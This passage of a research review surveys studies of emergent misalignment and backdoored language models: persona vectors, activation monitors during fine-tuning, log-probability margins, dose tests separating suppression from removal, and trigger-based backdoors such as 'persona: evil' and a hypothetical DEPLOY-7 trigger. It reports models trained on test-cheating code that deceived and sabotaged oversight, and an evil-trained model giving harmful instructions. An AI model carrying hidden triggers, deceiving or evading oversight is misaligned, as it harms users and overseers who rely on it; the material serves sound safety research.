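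In another experiment, the researchers trained GPT-4o on coding answers that cheat on tests. The model scored zero on the same misalignment test, but its toxic persona feature was more active than in a control model trained on answers that didn't cheat. On other tests, it deceived, sabotaged oversight and invented facts more than the control did. The feature's higher activity was therefore a sign of a change in behavior that the main test didn't measure.

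When the researchers chose this feature, they already knew which trait they were looking for, but an auditor usually wouldn't. When the researchers ranked features using only the training data, without the misalignment test, the toxic persona feature was still among the top 100. A person could read a list that short, but would still have to recognize the important feature.

*Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026) provides some evidence that a shift of this kind can affect behavior. The researchers averaged the change fine-tuning made to activations on the training prompts, then added a multiple of this average to the original model's activations on prompts from another domain. This caused significantly more misalignment than adding a random vector.

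### Monitoring activations during training

Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, fine-tuned four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters and ran each one on 115 neutral prompts every 10 training steps. They averaged the activations at the last token and projected the average onto seven trait directions, including honesty, harmlessness and power-seeking. A small predictor, fitted to other training runs, estimated the rate of misaligned answers from the changes in these seven projections and raised an alarm if the estimate exceeded 6%.

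On new datasets, the monitor missed 1.8% of the checkpoints where the measured rate was above 6% and raised false alarms at 2.0% of the others. In 20 of 24 dangerous runs, the first alarm came at or before the checkpoint where the measured rate passed the threshold. Neutral prompts can therefore reveal the change using far fewer resources than sampling and judging answers, but the 20 runs include ties, so they don't show how often the alarm came first. In a backdoored model, Haselhorst and colleagues' score for prompts near the trigger also rose before the backdoor became reliable.

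The size of the shift was not enough to identify a dangerous model. In Llama and Gemma, training on ordinary math problems shifted activations in almost the same direction as training on bad medical advice, but less far. Two Llama runs shifted equally far along the main axis of change, but one model gave misaligned answers 4.0% of the time and the other 29.2%. The monitor needed all seven projections to tell them apart, and Nghiem and colleagues warn that it may need recalibrating for a different model or training method.

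Earlier work had linked the onset of misalignment to a sharp turn in the direction in which training moves a model's added weights. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, question this warning sign. They trained Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on risky financial advice, then safe advice, then risky advice again. The turn appeared in the first phase but not in the later ones, and across training such turns did not consistently match changes in behavior.

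Their results also show how easily someone can mistake a feature of the data for a lasting effect of earlier training. After about 40 safe examples, the misaligned model gave far fewer misaligned answers, and the second round of risky advice hardly affected it, so it seemed to have become immune. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When the researchers matched the lengths, risky advice could misalign the model again. Any claim that earlier training makes a model learn something faster or slower needs a control like this.

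### Persona vectors in a model with a trigger

A persona vector is a direction for a character trait, such as evil or a tendency to flatter. Runjin Chen and colleagues introduced a method in 2025 that finds this direction using only a written description of the trait. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), the projection of a prompt's last activation on a persona vector predicts how strongly the trait will appear in the next answer. This prediction does not extend to the effects of later training.

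Su, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models*, used an evil persona vector to study Qwen2.5-14B after training on health advice. Examples with larger shifts along the vector were associated with stronger evil expression after training, and answers written by an evil character produced larger shifts than merely incorrect advice did. But they measured the shift by comparing the finished model's activations with the original's, so the result doesn't show that the shift could have predicted the trait in advance.

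They also trained a cue-conditioned version on 500 questions with a trigger such as "persona: evil" and malicious answers, plus the same kind of questions with no trigger and harmless answers. The projection on the evil vector and the evil rating of the answers both rose sharply with the trigger and stayed near baseline without it. This is evidence against a large hidden shift toward evil in that model, but the measurement could easily miss a small one because it averaged activations over the model's own answers. Harmless text probably produces harmless-looking activations in any model, so comparing the fine-tuned and original models on identical text would be a more sensitive test.

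A low projection on one kind of prompt also doesn't predict how the model will behave on another kind. Su and colleagues trained a model on evil answers without a trigger, and its projections were near baseline on harmful requests that it refused. When they framed harmful requests to suit the evil character, the model gave usable harmful instructions 81% of the time, compared with 0% for the original Qwen model. The successful prompts also produced high projections, so the vector tracked the trait when a prompt activated it, but the projections on refused requests didn't reveal that the model could behave this way.

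### A margin that moves before the answers do

Sampled answers are a blunt instrument when a trait is rare. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, therefore relies mainly on a log-probability margin. For a question q, a misaligned answer a⁺ and an aligned answer a⁻ of similar length, the margin is

M(θ) = log p(a⁺ | q) − log p(a⁻ | q),

where θ stands for the model's weights and p is the probability that the model assigns to the whole answer. Africa and Holmes used the same kind of measure for reckless advice. Nadaf averaged it over 195 pairs of answers to 75 questions unrelated to the training data. In the original Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, the average was about −79 nats, so the model strongly preferred the aligned answers.

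Suppose a misaligned answer has a log-probability of −150 and an aligned one has −70, a margin of −80. If training raises the margin to −40, the misaligned answer becomes e⁴⁰ times as likely relative to the aligned one. It is still e⁴⁰ times less likely than the aligned one, so a tester who samples answers will almost never see it.

Nadaf fine-tuned the model on either insecure code or the same code presented as material for a security course. In earlier work by Betley and colleagues, training on the educational version had largely avoided emergent misalignment. Nadaf's judged answers didn't show this difference. The insecure-code models gave misaligned answers 1.8% to 5.2% of the time, and the educational ones 4.5% to 8.0%. The original model gave none in 400 answers.

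A difference did appear in the very first training step. The training method, Adam, begins by moving every weight by about the same amount in whichever direction reduces the loss. If L is the loss on the training data, this step is

u = −sign(∇L),

and its effect on the margin, for a small step, is proportional to

R = ∇M · u.

Suppose a model has two weights, with ∇L = (0.2, −5) and ∇M = (1, 4). The step is (−1, 1), and R is −1 + 4 = 3. The step raises the margin, so learning the training data also makes the misaligned answer more likely.

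R was higher for insecure code than for educational code on 69% of the 75 questions, but the difference was only about 7% of the level the two shared. The first step on harmless conversations tended more strongly to raise the margin than the first step on insecure code did. Someone who measured R for a single dataset, without a closely matched control, could therefore mistake harmless training for dangerous training.

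### How much the first step predicts

To see whether R predicts the effect of real training, Nadaf trained three models on each dataset and measured their margins at six points. The table gives the correlation across questions between R and the rise in the margin, along with the average rise.

| Training step | Insecure code: correlation | Insecure code: rise in nats | Educational code: correlation | Educational code: rise in nats |
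|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.80 | 37.4 | 0.77 | 34.5 |
| 100 | 0.79 | 38.7 | 0.78 | 34.8 |
| 375 | 0.79 | 39.5 | 0.78 | 35.0 |

About 95% of the margins' final rise had occurred by step 20, so predicting the margins at step 375 from the first step was hardly more difficult than predicting them at step 20.

The forecast also gives little information about the trait itself. Nadaf points out that R mostly predicts how easily the margin on a given question moves under any training. R from one dataset predicted the changes caused by the other nearly as well, and the educational code also raised the average margin. The forecast indicates which questions' margins will change most, but a developer who wants to know whether a dataset will make a model misaligned needs the small difference between the datasets.

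The same method gives a hint about inoculation. Adding a prompt that made the bad answers unsurprising reduced how strongly the first training step pushed the model toward misalignment. A scrambled version of the prompt had only about a tenth of that effect. This fits the idea that a model has less to learn from data that the prompt already accounts for. But Nadaf didn't continue this training to the end, so we don't know how much of the effect would have lasted.

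### Removing a persona during and after training

Nadaf also looked for the internal structure behind emergent misalignment before any misaligned training. The original model wrote a neutral answer to each question. It then read each answer after two different system prompts, one describing the answer's writer as dangerously reckless and the other as carefully cautious. The text of the answer was identical both times, so the difference in activations reflected what the model had been told about the writer.

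Nadaf repeated this for medicine, finance, sports and code. The main directions of difference overlapped far more than random directions would, and most of the overlap lay outside a similar set of directions for writing style. This gave a small persona subspace, with at most four directions at each of three layers. Adding the subspace's leading direction to the original model's activations produced misaligned answers 45.4% of the time at the highest strength that kept the answers coherent. Adding a random direction at the same strengths produced no misaligned answers.

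Nadaf then ablated the subspace, either throughout fine-tuning on harmful advice or only while an already misaligned model was generating text. As a control, Nadaf did the same with a random subspace of the same dimension.

| When Nadaf removed the subspace | Misaligned answers, no removal | Persona subspace removed | Random subspace removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| During training | 27.7% | 0.0% | 27.5% |
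| While the trained model was writing | 27.9% | 17.7% | 28.2% |

Removing the direction during training prevented misalignment completely, even though nothing was removed during testing. Removing it after training reduced misalignment by only 36%. The trained model may have had other ways to produce misaligned answers, or the later intervention may have been weaker. In either case, the direction's necessity for acquiring the trait was a poor guide to how well removing it later would work.

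Prevention had a major drawback, because the rate at which the model gave the reckless advice it was being trained to give fell from 90.2% to zero. This drop isn't independent of the prevention result, since a judge scored both on the same alignment scale. Still, Nadaf can't say whether the intervention prevented misalignment specifically or the ability to play a bad character at all. The random subspace was also an imperfect control, because the model probably uses it less than the persona subspace.

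Other ways of blocking the persona during training worked less well. When Nadaf blocked weight changes along the persona subspace but left the activations alone, 26.6% of answers were misaligned, compared with 26.7% without the block. Grant and colleagues likewise found that removing the training signal along an evil direction had almost no effect. Nadaf cites an experiment by Lyndon Drake and Zandi Eberstadt in which steering a model away from the persona during training raised misalignment from 24% to 51%. One possible reason is that the model learns to compensate for the steering during training and continues to do so after the steering stops.

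Further training on good data can remove broad misalignment without fully undoing what the model learned. Wang and colleagues took a GPT-4o model that had been trained on insecure code and retrained it for 35 steps on either secure code or correct health advice. Misalignment fell to 0.1% with secure code and 0.5% with health advice. After longer retraining, the model given health advice was still more likely to write insecure code than the model given secure code. Wang and colleagues suggest that training on an unrelated subject mainly suppresses the spread of misalignment. None of these experiments involved a trigger.

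### Telling suppression from removal

A model that has stopped showing a trait may have lost it or may only need a stronger push to show it. Nadaf's dose test is meant to distinguish the two by measuring how strong a push the model needs.

The test began with a weight edit. Nadaf took the six matrices that write into the residual stream at the three chosen layers and deleted the part of their output that lies in the persona subspace. Then Nadaf injected the persona direction into the activations,

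h ← h + α s u,

where u is the direction, s is the typical length of an activation at that layer, and α is the dose. At α = 0.15, the added vector is 15% as long as a typical activation. The onset is the smallest tested dose that raises the average margin by 4 nats over the same model's margin without an injection.

If the edit removed the model's capacity for the trait, bringing it back should take a higher dose, or each increase in dose should have less effect. If the edit only suppressed the trait, the same dose should work as before.

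| Model | Injected direction | Onset dose | Rise in margin per unit of dose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | persona | 0.15 | 62.9 |
| Edited | persona | 0.15 | 76.4 |
| Edited | random | not reached | 1.1 |

The edit didn't raise the onset, and the edited model responded slightly more strongly to the injection. Nadaf tested doses 0.075 apart, so the test would have missed a small change in the onset, but the steeper response is also evidence against removal. When Nadaf looked for the persona directions again in the edited model, about 97% of what appeared lay in the subspace that the edit had supposedly cleared, so other parts of the model were evidently still writing to it.

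This is good evidence that the edit failed, but weaker evidence about trained traits. The "original" model in the table is ordinary Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, which had never been trained on harmful advice, so the test concerns a persona the model could already represent. The injection also adds the persona direction directly to the residual stream, bypassing the edited matrices, so the edit was unlikely to change how later layers responded. Nadaf measured only margins in this test, not written answers.

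In a separate edit, Nadaf subtracted the persona part from the weight changes of three misaligned fine-tuned models. This part made up only about 0.3% of the total change by size, and removing it didn't selectively reduce misalignment. All these edits used the same method to translate activation directions into weight changes, so another kind of edit might work better.

In a test more relevant to cues, Nadaf gave the edited model an inoculation-style prompt without any injection. The margin rose, but the paper's main text and appendix are inconsistent about whether it reached the onset. Either way, this model had no harmful training, so the rise isn't evidence of a hidden learned trait.

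For a model trained with a trigger, the dose test would need a third model for comparison. Suppose the original model starts mentioning whales at a dose of 0.15 along a whale direction, and the whale model, without DEPLOY-7, starts at 0.10. If a matched control started at 0.15, that would suggest that whale training had moved the model closer to the point where it mentions whales. If a removal method then stopped the whale answers to DEPLOY-7, but the model still started mentioning whales at 0.10 without the trigger, the method would have suppressed the habit without reversing this change. A return to 0.15 would be better evidence of removal, although the trait might still exist in a form that the chosen direction misses.

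### Does an old backdoor make a new one easier to learn?

In *BackFlush*, Rachapudi, Vatsi and colleagues (2026) studied cue-conditioned models. They report that a model with backdoors learns a new one more easily than a clean model does, and propose using this to detect backdoors without knowing the trigger. If they are right, a hidden trait would measurably affect further training.

Their main evidence comes from Llama-3.2-1B. They split a set of artificial triggers and harmful responses into two halves and used one half to give a model nine backdoors. Then they trained this model and a clean one on a single new trigger from the other half. The backdoored model's loss started much lower, but the two models' losses were similar after the first 20 steps. The gap was about the same whether the model began with one backdoor or nine.

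The paper's evidence suggests that the backdoored model had a head start, with less left to learn, but doesn't suggest that it learned the rest faster. Suppose the backdoored model starts with a loss of 3, the clean model starts with 5, and both soon reach 0.5 in the same amount of time. The clean model's loss has fallen by 4.5 and the backdoored model's by only 2.5.

The head start may also have little to do with triggers. The old and new backdoors came from the same set, so the first nine could have taught the model what kind of response to give, such as short hateful or false statements. A model trained on similar responses without triggers might have the same advantage. Rachapudi and colleagues compared the backdoored model only with a clean one, so they can't separate these explanations. Rao and colleagues found a similar problem with answer length.

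To remove backdoors, the same paper proposes training the model on unrelated science questions, then making it unlearn them by pushing its internal representations of those questions in the opposite direction. In three larger models, this reduced the success rate of the original triggers from more than 93% to less than 1%. But the trait could remain even if the original triggers rarely work. A stricter test would check whether the cleaned models respond to similar triggers, or relearn the backdoor faster than models that never had it.

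For a fairer test of further training, a researcher could train the whale model and its matched control on a few whale answers without DEPLOY-7, then count how many examples each needs before it brings up whales on new prompts. If the whale model needed fewer, its earlier training would have helped it learn. That still wouldn't show that its uncued activations had already shifted toward whales. A fully gated model might also learn quickly, because it can already steer an answer toward whales and only has to learn to do so without the cue.
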